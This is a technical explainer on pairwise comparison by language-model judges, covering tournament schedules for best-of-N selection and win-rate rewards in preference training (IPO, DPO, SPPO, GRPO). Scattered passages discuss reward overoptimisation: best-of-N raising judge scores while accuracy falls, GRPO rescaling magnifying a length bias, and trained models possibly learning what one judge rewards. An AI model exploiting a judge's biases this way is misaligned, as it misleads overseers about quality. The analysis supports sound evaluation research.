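A judge that grades answers one at a time needs 64 calls for 64 answers. Comparing them in pairs takes between 63 and 2,016 calls, depending on how the pairs are chosen, and twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel order bias.

| Schedule | Comparisons | Rounds in sequence | What decides the choice | Effect of one reversed verdict |
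|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 2,016 | 1 | Borda score | Changes a win rate by 0.016 |
| Knockout | 63 | 6 | Winning every match | Can eliminate the best answer |
| Four random opponents each | 128 | 1 | Win rate or Bradley–Terry score | Changes a win rate by 0.25 |
| Ring and four pivots | 310 | 2 | Average win probability | Changes a win rate by 0.17, or 0.016 for a pivot |

The number of rounds affects how long a user waits, because comparisons within a round can run at the same time, but each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

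Kwok and colleagues call the last schedule the Probabilistic Pivot Tournament. It arranges the answers in a random circle and compares each one with its two neighbours. The k answers with the best results become pivots, and every answer then meets every pivot. The number of comparisons is

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

which gives 64 + 240 + 6 = 310 for 64 answers and four pivots. This formula counts some pairs twice, since the pivots have already met their neighbours in the circle. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which uses the schedule for command-line agents, skips the repeats. That would bring the total for 64 answers down to between 302 and 305. But *Mid-Harness* uses four pivots for only eight candidates, which takes 22 to 25 comparisons when a full round robin takes 28. The schedule only saves much when the pool is large.

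### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose only one of the 64 answers is right. The judge picks it over any given wrong answer 86% of the time, and chooses between two wrong answers at random. In a round robin, the right answer almost always gets the most wins. In a knockout, it has to win six matches in a row, which happens about 40% of the time. If each answer faces four random opponents, the right answer comes first about 14% of the time, because about four wrong answers typically win all their comparisons by luck.

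The knockout does better than matching answers against random opponents, with half as many comparisons, because its later rounds involve only answers that are still winning. Taking the majority of five independent verdicts in each match would raise its success rate to 88%, with 315 comparisons. The knockout also does much better when right answers are common. If each answer has an even chance of being right, a knockout with one verdict per match returns a right answer 99.8% of the time.

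All these figures assume that the judge's errors are independent, which they usually aren't, so real selectors do worse.

Repeating the verdicts can also change which answer a knockout favours. In the four-answer example, with a random bracket and one verdict per match, B wins 48% of the time and A wins 30%, because A has to win two matches that are close to coin flips. If the judge repeats each match until the likelier winner is clear, A wins every time. In the X, Y, Z cycle, the same repetition makes the result depend entirely on the draw, because whichever candidate sits out the first match wins the second.

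*LLaMA-Berry* (2024), an earlier system that searched a tree of solutions to maths problems, ranked them with an "Enhanced Borda Count". If one solution beat a second and the second beat a third, it counted the first as beating the third. It then ranked solutions by how many others each one beat, directly or through such a chain. This fills in missing comparisons with little computation, but a single wrong verdict can do a lot of damage. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and the judge wrongly prefers D to A, every answer beats every other through some chain, so all four tie and another rule has to separate them.

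### OpenDeepThink step by step

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, combine pairwise selection with rewriting. Their main experiment uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write programs, compare them and improve them. For each problem, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes 20 solutions independently.
2. It compares each solution with four random others, 40 comparisons in all. For each pair it chooses a winner or declares a tie, and writes one sentence about each solution's main strength or flaw.
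3. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the verdicts into scores, with a tie as half a win for each side and a small penalty on extreme scores.
4. The five lowest-scoring solutions drop out. The model rewrites the other 15 using the comments, and may abandon an approach completely. The five highest-scoring solutions also stay in the pool unchanged, so the pool still has 20 members.
5. Steps 2 to 4 happen three times in total.
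6. The model compares each surviving solution with ten others, 100 comparisons in all, and a last Bradley–Terry fit picks the one to return.

This takes 20 + 3 × (40 + 15) + 100 = 285 model calls. Most run in parallel, so only eight must run one after another, which takes about 27 minutes at a typical 200 seconds per call. The researchers chose Bradley–Terry scores over win rates to correct for uneven schedules.

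They tested the method on 192 competition programming problems, using test cases the model never saw. They grouped the problems by how often the first 20 solutions passed. In the table, "first selection" means returning the top solution after the first 40 comparisons, before any rewriting.

| Problems | One sample | First selection | Full loop | A right answer among the first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
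| Easy (53) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium (75) | 76% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Hard (64) | 11% | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| All (192) | 61% | 72% | 83% | 83% |

### Selection and rewriting

Selection alone raised the overall pass rate from 61% to 72%, half of the 22-point gain that a perfect selector could have achieved. The rest of the process added another 11 points. The size of each contribution depended on the difficulty of the problem. On medium problems, selection produced 19 of the 23 points gained. On hard problems, the full loop gained 39 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute 14 of those points to selection, because the selected solution from the final pool passed 50% of the time and a random one passed 36%. They attribute the other 25 to better solutions in the pool.

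The split isn't exact, because the comparisons also determine which solutions the model rewrites and what comments it sees. Zhou and colleagues also credit the denser final comparison with raising the pass rate on hard problems from 42% to 50%. But the model rewrote the solutions once more between those two measurements, so the extra comparisons may explain only part of the increase.

A separate test measured how much the comments help. The model rewrote 500 solutions, of which 306 were wrong and 194 right. With no comments, it fixed 48 wrong solutions and broke 4 right ones. With comments from four comparisons, it fixed 74 and broke 6. The net improvement was 44 solutions without comments and 68 with them, so nearly two thirds of the improvement with comments came from giving the model another attempt.

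Rewriting solutions can lose correct answers as well as create them. Singh and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly merges several solutions into one. The share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool fell with each round. OpenDeepThink reduces this risk by keeping its top solutions unchanged.

The gains can be much smaller when the pool is small. Tomihari and Ichikawa tested two models on eight benchmarks, with three or five answers per problem. Selection with a verifier based on Kwok and colleagues' work beat the first answer in 11 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, but by only 1.3 points on average across all 16. Their own method repairs the top two answers and tries a new approach when the pool looks weak, then selects again. It added another 0.7 points on average. Some benchmarks left little room for improvement, since one model already solved 98.6% of MATH-500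 on its first attempt.

OpenDeepThink also made some answers worse. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many academic fields, the selected answer was right 58.5% of the time before rewriting and 54.3% after two rounds. Accuracy rose by 5 points in mathematics, 14 in biology and medicine, and 17 in physics, but fell by 25 in the humanities and social sciences and by 30 in a mixed "other" category. The researchers conclude that the method helps where the judge can distinguish right answers from wrong ones and amplifies errors where it can't. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the 25-point drop is two questions out of eight and the physics gain is one out of six. A more informative result is that returning the most common answer became 3.1 points more accurate over the same rounds. The pool of answers had probably improved a little, while the judge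 had got worse at choosing from it.

### How much better pairs were than single grades

Zhou and colleagues tested the judge on 500 pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. When it compared the two directly, it chose the right one 86% of the time. When it marked each solution separately as correct or incorrect, it marked both accurately in only 59% of pairs. It marked 96.4% of the right solutions as correct, but also 37.8% of the wrong ones.

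The difference between these two figures overstates the advantage of direct comparison for selection. In most of the single-grading failures, the judge accepted both solutions, and a selector can break such ties at random. The reported percentages imply that the judge tied the two solutions in about 40% of pairs and ranked the wrong one higher in less than 1%. Breaking the ties at random would therefore give about 79%, so direct comparison is better by 7 points instead of 27.

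The results for whole pools are mixed too. When the judge graded the first 20 solutions individually, 14 times each, its choice passed on 26% of hard problems. The Bradley–Terry choice from the same solutions passed on 23%, but the pairwise comparisons needed only 40 calls, while the grades needed 280. Neither method came close to the 50% that a perfect selector would have achieved, which suggests that the judge's errors on hard problems weren't independent.

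Pairwise comparison has a clearer advantage over a second baseline. In this baseline, the model improved each solution six times without seeing the others, then graded each final version on its own eight times. This took 300 calls, about as many as OpenDeepThink. A random solution from this pool passed on 33% of hard problems, and the selected one on 41%. In OpenDeepThink's final pool, the figures were 36% and 50%. Selection added 8 points with single grades and 14 points with pairs. About 3 points of the 9-point difference between 41% and 50% come from OpenDeepThink's better pool, although the researchers attribute all of it to selection.

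### Comparing the leading answers more often

V1 also gives more comparisons to close contests. It first pairs every solution with a random opponent, then matches those that have had few comparisons against opponents with similar scores. The remaining comparisons follow the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, in which players meet others with similar results. With 16 solutions, V1 uses 16 to 48 comparisons, while a round robin would use 120.

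In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10. The solution with the higher rating wins, and the comparison's weight is the difference between the ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum. A solution's score is the weighted share of its comparisons that it wins, counting a tie as half a win.

This score behaves differently from a Borda score. Suppose the model rates A one point above each of B, C and D, and rates B four points above C and six above D. A scores 1 because it has no losses, and B scores 10/11, or 0.91. If the close verdict between A and B had gone the other way, B would score 1 and A would score 0.67. The narrowest possible verdict therefore decides the winner here, even though the weights are meant to limit the influence of narrow verdicts.

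Singh and colleagues report that V1 improved accuracy by up to 10% over grading each solution alone, on tests of programming and mathematics. Both methods used a scale from 1 to 10, so a finer scale doesn't explain the gain. V1 also did better when both methods used the same total number of calls. However, the Swiss system uses some comparisons on solutions near the bottom of the table, which helps to rank all the solutions but not to find the best one.

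The pivot tournament avoids most of this waste by choosing its pivots from the leaders. Kwok and colleagues' judge also sees two attempts at once and rates each on a scale of 20 levels. The system averages all 20 possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, then averages over several criteria and repeated calls and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The win probability is a logistic function of the difference between the two ratings, so the largest possible difference gives a win probability of only 0.73. The curve is nearly straight over this range, so an attempt's final score is close to one half plus a quarter of the gap between its average rating and its opponents' average rating.

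In tests with 20 attempts per task, accuracy rose with the number of pivots, and the researchers report that the method beat V1 with fewer comparisons. The full system solved 86.5% of Terminal-Bench V2 tasks. That figure also depends on the agents that made the attempts, so it doesn't measure how good the schedule is.

Averaging the results creates a small bias towards pivots. Kwok and colleagues divide each attempt's total by its number of comparisons, which corrects for pivots having more comparisons but not for the strength of the opponents. Suppose there are 64 attempts, and two equally good ones, only one of them a pivot, each have a win probability of 0.5 against any other pivot and 0.6 against any other attempt. The pivot is compared with the 3 other pivots and 60 weaker attempts, for an average of 0.595. The other is compared with 4 pivots and 2 weaker neighbours, for an average of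 0.533. A Bradley–Terry fit would correct for this. The bias does no harm if the best attempt becomes a pivot, but each attempt has only two comparisons in which to qualify.

### Voting on separate aspects

In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) keep the knockout format, which needs few matches, and try to make each match more reliable. Several judges compare the same two answers, and each considers only one aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. The answer with more votes advances. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagree, its vote goes to one of the answers at random.

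Having several judges vote on each match helps in a knockout because one wrong decision in any round eliminates the right answer. If only one of eight answers is right, it has to win three matches. With a single judge that is right 70% of the time, it survives all three about 34% of the time. If five such judges vote independently, the majority is right 84% of the time, and the right answer survives about 59% of the time. Guan and Du acknowledge that language models share errors, so the real benefit should be smaller. Giving the judges different questions should make their errors less alike than asking the same question five times.

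The aspect-wise tournament was tested with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B on two sets of competition mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and two chess tasks. It did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, compared with choosing the most common answer, using a reward model, or having the same aspect judges approve or reject each answer separately. The gains were largest on open-ended tasks. A knockout tournament with a general judge and the same budget also did worse, so both the comparisons and the division into aspects seem to contribute.

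Guan and Du describe the tournament and separate approvals as needing comparable computation, since for eight answers each judge decides seven matches or eight approvals. But showing each pair in both orders doubles the tournament's calls, so with five judges it takes 70 calls, while separate approvals take 40.

A user can also change the result by adding an aspect or increasing the weight of an existing one. In the tests, this favoured shorter solutions in mathematics and more aggressive moves in chess. If the aspects conflict and the votes form a cycle, the draw influences which answer wins.

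### When the most wins guarantee an acceptable answer

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) divide the answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones and assume that at least one is acceptable. They prove that if the judge always picks an acceptable answer over an unacceptable one, then any answer with the most wins in a round robin is acceptable.

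To prove it, let U be the number of unacceptable answers. Every acceptable answer beats all U of them, so it has at least U wins. An unacceptable answer can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it has at most U − 1 wins. The judge's other verdicts don't matter, so its preferences among the acceptable answers can be arbitrary, even cyclic. This helps because pairs of acceptable answers are often the hardest to judge.

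A knockout has the same guarantee, since only another acceptable answer can eliminate an acceptable one. With a perfect judge, the knockout's 63 comparisons would therefore be as good as the round robin's 2,016. The extra comparisons let a round robin tolerate some errors. Acceptable answers also win comparisons against each other, so the one with the most wins has at least (G − 1)/2 wins in addition to those against unacceptable answers. An acceptable answer therefore still comes first if the judge is wrong about fewer than G/2 of the mixed pairs. If ten answers are acceptable, one of them still comes first despite any four errors, but if only one is acceptable, a single error can make it lose.

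This is a worst-case result, and the guarantee that Hanneke and colleagues build on the lemma needs a very accurate judge. Suppose a model gives an acceptable answer 10% of the time and the user wants one 95% of the time. Their theorem requires 37 samples, which form 666 pairs. It also requires that, for a random pair, the chance that only one answer is acceptable and the judge picks the other is below about 1 in 27,000. Real judges make far more errors than that. They can still choose well when their errors are scattered, as in the example with one right answer among 64, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

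### A strong grader that beat both tournaments

Grading each answer separately can work better than comparing pairs when the grader knows what to look for. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had the model o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems. Experts scored every proof from 0 to 7. The researchers then compared several ways of choosing one proof per problem, all using o3 as the judge.

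The grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five separate grades. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for always choosing the best proof and 2.48 for a judge that only marked proofs as correct or incorrect. It also chose better proofs than round-robin and knockout tournaments at every pool size, though both tournaments did better than picking at random.

ProofGrader had a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, and it did much worse without them. Someone asking a new question has neither. If the pairwise judges didn't have this material, we learn more from the result about the value of a marking scheme than about single grades. A fair test would give both kinds of judge the same material.

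For 16 proofs, ProofGrader needs 80 grades, which is fewer than the 120 comparisons in a round robin but more than the 15 in a single knockout.

A grader's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it selects the best answer. On a separate set of 435 proofs in the same study, the reference material reduced o3's average error from 1.68 points to 0.96. But o3's agreement with the experts on the order of proofs for the same problem, measured by Kendall's tau, rose only from 0.435 to 0.502. Much of the improvement came from correcting grades that were too high or too low overall, and shifting the grades of all the answers to a problem equally doesn't change which one ranks first.

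Landesberg (2026) similarly argues that a judge's overall correlation with the true scores is weak evidence of how well it chooses among N answers to the same prompt. As an extreme example, suppose three quarters of the variation in quality comes from some prompts being easier than others, and one quarter from differences between answers to the same prompt. A judge that measures each prompt's difficulty perfectly but gives every answer to a given prompt the same grade has a correlation of 0.87 with the true scores, yet chooses among those answers no better than chance.

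### When pairs are worth their cost

Comparisons can help only if the pool contains both right and wrong answers. On OpenDeepThink's easy problems, one sample was enough. When no answer is right, the developer needs new or rewritten answers.

The judge also has to be better at comparing answers than at grading them on the task. A developer can check this with pairs of right and wrong answers to the same problem, as Zhou and colleagues did, but should count a tie between two grades as half right. The advantage of comparing will probably be small when the grader has a good marking scheme, and large when its grades are coarse. Kwok and colleagues found that ordinary single ratings tied 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench.

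Drawing more samples leaves less of the budget for comparing them. In a simulation based on ten hard programming problems, where each sample and each comparison used one call, Zhou and colleagues found that the best number of samples grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.6. With ten times the budget, it would be best to draw about four times as many samples and compare each one about two and a half times as often. If comparisons used much less of the budget than samples, it would make sense to run more comparisons. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiment, different scoring rules chose about equally good answers from the same 64 samples, which suggests that the choice of rule matters less than the quality of the samples and the judge.

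Grading every answer first and then comparing only those that pass often takes fewer judge calls than comparing them all. Tomihari and Ichikawa's method grades every answer and directly compares only the top two. The error rates in Zhou and colleagues' judge test allow a rough estimate of the possible reduction in calls. If one of 64 answers is right, a single round of grading would keep it 96% of the time and reject all but about 24 of the wrong ones. A knockout among the remaining 25, with five independent verdicts per match, would then return the right answer about 87% of the time overall. That takes 184 calls, while the same knockout among all 64 answers takes 315 and succeeds 88% of the time. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the wrong answers that pass the first round are likely to be the most convincing ones.

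## Win rates as rewards in training and in sequences of actions

Best-of-N doesn't change the model, so every new question requires extra samples and comparisons. Training can make the improvement permanent. Developers usually fit a reward model first, but they can also use win probabilities as the reward.

The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward is its average win probability against the others. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above one half and lowers the probability of the rest.

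Suppose a model writes A, B and D from the four-answer example with probability 1/3 each. A simple update multiplies each probability by exp(η × (win rate − 0.5)), where η sets the size of the step, and then rescales the results to sum to one. With η = 1, the update looks like this:

| Answer | Win rate against the other two | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.550 | 1.05 | 35% |
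| B | 0.675 | 1.19 | 39% |
| D | 0.275 | 0.80 | 26% |

Training can't set each answer's probability separately, because all of a language model's answers depend on the same weights. Instead, it adjusts the weights to approximate this update, which also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody compared.

### Fixed opponents and a penalty for change

Suppose the opponents come from a fixed source, such as the starting model's outputs, and let w(i) be answer i's average win probability against them. With no limit on training, the best policy would always write the answer with the highest w, which is risky because the judge may have overrated it.

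*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-N, which also shifts outputs towards high scores, can reduce accuracy even as scores rise. If each answer is rare and there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by about N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of the model's outputs that score lower. With N = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and a median answer becomes half as likely. On school mathematics problems, the average score of the selected answers kept rising with N, while their accuracy peaked and then fell.

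Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(i)/π₀(i)) over the new policy's outputs. The goal is then to maximise

sum over i of π(i) × w(i) − τ × sum over i of π(i) × log(π(i)/π₀(i))

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the derivative w(i) − τ × log(π(i)/π₀(i)) − τ must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(i) gives

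π(i) = π₀(i) × exp(w(i)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model writes each of the four answers equally often and also supplies the opponents, τ = 0.1 gives B a probability of 69% and A 20%.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO), which learns this policy from stored choices without estimating w. IPO in effect minimises the average of (h − 1/(2τ))² over the pairs, where h is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's. The target for h is therefore finite, even if the same answer wins every time.

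### Near-certain wins

Bradley–Terry training gives near-certain wins much more weight than training on win probabilities does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when a Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences exactly, ordinary RLHF maximises the same objective as win-probability training, but with log-odds in place of win probabilities. The log-odds that i beats j are s_i − s_j, where s_i and s_j are their Bradley–Terry scores, so averaging the log-odds over opponents gives s_i minus a constant.

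Raising a win probability from 0.50 to 0.60 multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does raising it from 0.990 to 0.9933. A reward based on log-odds therefore increases by the same amount in both cases, while a reward based on win rate increases about 30 times as much in the first case.

If a model starts out writing two answers, i and j, equally often and faces opponents drawn from the same two, the penalties in the table (τ = 0.25 for win rates and τ = 1 for log-odds) make the two methods agree on close contests.

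| Probability that i beats j | How often the win-rate policy writes i | How often the log-odds policy writes i |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 83% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 88% | 99% |
| 1.00 | 88% | 100% |

In the last row, the log-odds are infinite, so the policy never outputs j, however strong the penalty. Small datasets often produce such rows. If i's true win rate is 80%, i will still win three out of three comparisons about half the time.

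Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the problem is worst for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on stored choices without a separate reward model. In methods that use one, the reward model rarely reaches the extreme values needed to fit unanimous choices, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

The equivalence with log-odds holds only when the Bradley–Terry model is true. In the four-answer example, the average log-odds are 0.85 for B and 0.15 for A, while the fitted scores are 0.71 and 0.16. A fit to a complete round robin always ranks answers in Borda order, but average log-odds may not.

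### Is win rate the right target?

*Preference learning made easy* argues that win rate is the only evaluation of a model that pairwise data alone can justify. The evaluation must rise with the win probability when there is one prompt, one possible answer and one opponent, and it must weight each prompt, answer and opponent by how often it occurs when there are several. The researchers proved that the only evaluations that meet both requirements are averages of h(p), where p is the win probability and h is any increasing function.

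This rules out some common measures, such as a reward model's accuracy on stored pairs, which is weak evidence about a policy that almost never produces the answers in those pairs.

The second requirement makes a mixture of answers exactly as good as the average of its parts, so variety has no value of its own. The theorem also leaves open the choice of h and of opponents. For example, it allows both log-odds and plain win probabilities. If a Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no penalty, all these versions have the same best policy. The model doesn't hold in the four-answer example, where the choice of opponents can determine whether A or B wins.

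The researchers also proved that lowering the DPO loss doesn't always raise the win rate. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers has the same flaw, and it may also fall short of the highest possible win rate even without a penalty. But in experiments, methods that maximise win rate directly did worse than the theory suggests, because they are hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than choices such as h did. The researchers therefore recommend running direct methods with several random seeds, and using win rate to choose which saved version of a DPO model to keep.

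### When the model plays against itself

In self-play, the opponents are the current model's own outputs, so they change after every update. In the example with A, B and D, B gains most at first because it beats D so often, but training also makes D rarer. If the model writes D with probability d, A's win rate minus B's is 0.05 − 0.40 × d. Once d falls below 12.5%, A gains faster than B and eventually becomes the most likely output. B would have stayed ahead if the opponent had always been the original model.

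If self-play converges, no answer with a nonzero probability can win more than half the time against the policy, because its probability would still be growing. The final policy is therefore an equilibrium mixture, a probability distribution over answers that no answer beats more than half the time.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) rewarded each output by the share of the model's other samples that it beat. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which can be unstable and requires memory for both. Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players that start with the same policy and follow the same update rule stay identical.

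The convergence theorem applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. After T rounds, this average is within 2R/T of an equilibrium, where R is the update rule's regret. For standard update rules, R grows roughly as √T, so the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

The latest policy may never converge. If the model starts with equal probabilities in the X, Y, Z cycle and takes very small steps, Z's probability swings between 33% and 91% forever, while its average over time approaches the equilibrium value of 67%. Larger steps make the swings wider. To use the average policy, a developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each answer, or train another model to imitate the mixture. Some newer algorithms make the latest policy converge, but often to the equilibrium of a game that includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

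The swings don't occur when A is a Condorcet winner, because A then scores above one half against every mixture that contains other answers, so its probability rises in every round. Even then, the theory assumes that each update follows the formula, which training a large neural network doesn't guarantee. Swamy and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks rather than language models. When they created cyclic preferences by combining groups of raters, using a reward model always led to a deterministic policy, while self-play found the mixture.

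Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied self-play to language models in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Their method, SPPO, trains the model until log(new probability/old probability) is close to η × (win rate − 0.5) for each sampled answer. This is the update from the start of this section without the rescaling, which makes little difference when the steps are small. Three rounds raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 17.1% to 28.5%.

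### Lopsided verdicts on similar answers

SPPO treats the judge's probabilities as exact targets. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that SPPO's usual judge, a small preference model called PairRM, often gave extreme win probabilities when comparing answers with nearly the same meaning. Training then pushed the model to separate answers that hardly differed.

S-SPPO measures the similarity S of two answers with a separate language model and moves the target towards one half:

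new target = 0.5 + (1 − S) × (win rate − 0.5)

If two answers have a similarity of 0.9, a win rate of 0.95 becomes 0.545. The researchers worried that weaker targets would make the trained model's internal representations of the winning and losing answers too alike, so they added a second term to the loss that pushes those representations apart.

Chen and colleagues followed SPPO's set-up, with about 60,000 prompts over three rounds, five sampled answers per prompt and PairRM as the judge. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, and the first two rows use GPT-4 as the judge.

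| Test | SPPO | S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length | 38.8% | 41.0% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, unadjusted | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| MT-Bench conversations, round 1 to round 3 | 8.01 to 7.93 | 8.03 to 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard difficult prompts, round 1 to round 3 | 31.0 to 29.8 | 30.0 to 31.5 |

The length-adjusted gain of about 2 points is a better measure of S-SPPO's improvement than the unadjusted gain of nearly 7, since its answers were about 11% longer. On Mistral-7B, the adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 30.8%. Two older methods in the same pipeline, DPO and IPO, finished at 22.3% and 20.1%.

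Most of the improvement seems to come from the softer targets. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the softer targets alone raised Llama's adjusted win rate from 44.8% to 46.2%. The representation term alone raised it to 45.2%, and both together raised it to 47.5%.

Answers with similar wording can differ in quality. For example, two long solutions to a maths problem may differ only in the final number, and S-SPPO would then weaken the most useful verdict. The experiments measured wins against a fixed opponent, so they don't test whether self-play produced a policy that no rival can beat.

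### Win rates within a group

The win rates within a group always average one half, however good or bad the answers are. If every answer invents its sources, training still raises the probability of the ones the judge prefers. The average reward also stays at one half throughout training, so it can't show whether the model is improving.

Rescaling the rewards hides even more. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Consider two groups of three answers:

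| Win rates in the group | Rewards after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |

After rescaling, a nearly even contest affects training as much as a completely one-sided one. If the small differences are random, this mostly adds noise. If they come from a slight, consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, training magnifies that bias whenever the answers are otherwise equal. Subtracting one half without dividing by the standard deviation would keep the second group's rewards small.

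### Tournament-GRPO

Judging every pair in a group is expensive. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, replace the round robin with repeated knockouts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the web and write long research reports, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts.
2. The judge compares them in random pairs, using five to seven criteria written for that question. Each winner gets a point and advances until only one attempt is left.
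3. The knockout runs M times with new random pairs, and the points add up.
4. The method rescales the totals so that the best attempt gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then adds a point for correct formatting.
5. GRPO uses these rewards to update the model.

With eight attempts, a knockout takes 7 comparisons and a round robin takes 28. The points aren't quite Borda scores, because an attempt has to keep winning to earn more. In a knockout among A, B, C and D, an answer's expected points are its Borda score (from the first match) plus its chance of winning the tournament (from the final). B would average 1.20 points and A 0.85.

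Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge picks two winners from each group of four. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Best method with separate grades | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Round-robin win rate | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout in pairs, M = 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
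| Knockout in pairs, M = 3 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Knockout in pairs, M = 4 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Groups of four, M = 8 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

The paper reports a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but this compares the best tournament with the round robin. GDPO, a method with separate grades, scored slightly higher than the round robin, so the gain over the strongest baseline is 4.38 points. That gain is also for the best of ten tournament settings. The ten settings averaged 51.8 after two passes, about one point above GDPO, and four scored below GDPO.

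More knockouts didn't reliably help, and each result comes from a single training run, so the uneven results across values of M could be mostly luck. Yang and colleagues had a judge score the same trained models three times and got nearly identical results, but this doesn't show how much the results would differ with a second training run.

The main evaluation used the same judge that supplied the training rewards. With a different judge, Qwen3-30B, four tournament settings scored between 38.6 and 43.1 after one pass, while the round robin scored 35.5. This is better evidence than the main evaluation that the models hadn't just learned to produce what one judge scores highly, although both judges come from the Qwen family. On a set of health questions, only one of four tournament settings beat the round robin, by 0.85 points.

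Training with knockout tournaments takes less time than with a round robin but more than with separate grades. It took 67.8 hours with three knockouts per question, 88.6 hours with a round robin and an average of 11.5 hours with separate grades. A developer using separate grades could use the time saved to train for longer or try several settings.

### Scoring each action in a sequence

Tournament-GRPO rewards each attempt as a whole. An agent may search several times before it answers, and every search in a winning attempt gets the same credit, including the useless ones. Swamy and colleagues also compared whole trajectories. This allows for preferences that depend on the full sequence of events, such as scoring well early without crossing a limit near the end, but it doesn't identify which steps determined which trajectory won.

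Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, instead give every action its own Borda score in every state. A state is the situation in which the learner has to act. If there are K possible actions, the score of action i in state s is

b(s,i) = (1/K) × sum over all actions j of p(i,j) in state s

where an action ties with itself. In each state, the learner shows a judge two actions and finds out which one the judge prefers. The pair can also affect which state comes next, much as the items on a recommendation page can change what the user wants to see afterwards. The learner's payoff at each step is the average Borda score of the two actions, and its goal is to maximise the total over all steps.

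This goal can conflict with comparing whole trajectories. Suppose a programmer chooses a quick plan or a careful one, then chooses between two ways of carrying it out. The quick plan produces a wrong program and the careful plan a right one, whichever way the programmer carries them out. A judge who considers only the first step prefers the quick plan 80% of the time. At the second step, the judge is indifferent between the two options, whichever plan was chosen. But the judge prefers a right program to a wrong one 95% of the time.

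| Plan | Borda score, first step | Borda score, second step | Total | Borda score of the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.275 |
| Careful | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.725 |

Adding up the step-by-step scores ranks the quick plan higher, although the careful plan wins when whole trajectories are compared. The second-step scores can't correct this mistake because they only compare options within the same state, where the average is always one half.

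A state can even look better because it contains a terrible option. Suppose one way of carrying out the quick plan produces a program that doesn't run, and the judge always prefers the wrong program to it. The wrong program's score rises to 0.75 and the quick plan's total rises to 1.40, although the plan's best result hasn't improved.

The step-by-step goal makes more sense for recommendations, where each choice matters to the user in itself. For a task with one final result, the judge would have to compare first steps by their likely results. Tsuchiya and colleagues note that the two approaches use different feedback and that neither reduces directly to the other.

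Their main result concerns regret, the learner's total shortfall from the best fixed policy. With H steps per episode, S states, K actions and T episodes, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee grows like

(H³ × S × K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

once T is large enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even if preferences change arbitrarily between episodes, provided the learner knows how its actions affect the next state. Having to learn those effects adds only terms that grow more slowly with T.

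If the displayed pair didn't affect the next state, H² would replace H³. With eight steps per episode, the effect on later states therefore doubles the regret, because a comparison that reveals the best action may also lead to worse states for the rest of the episode.

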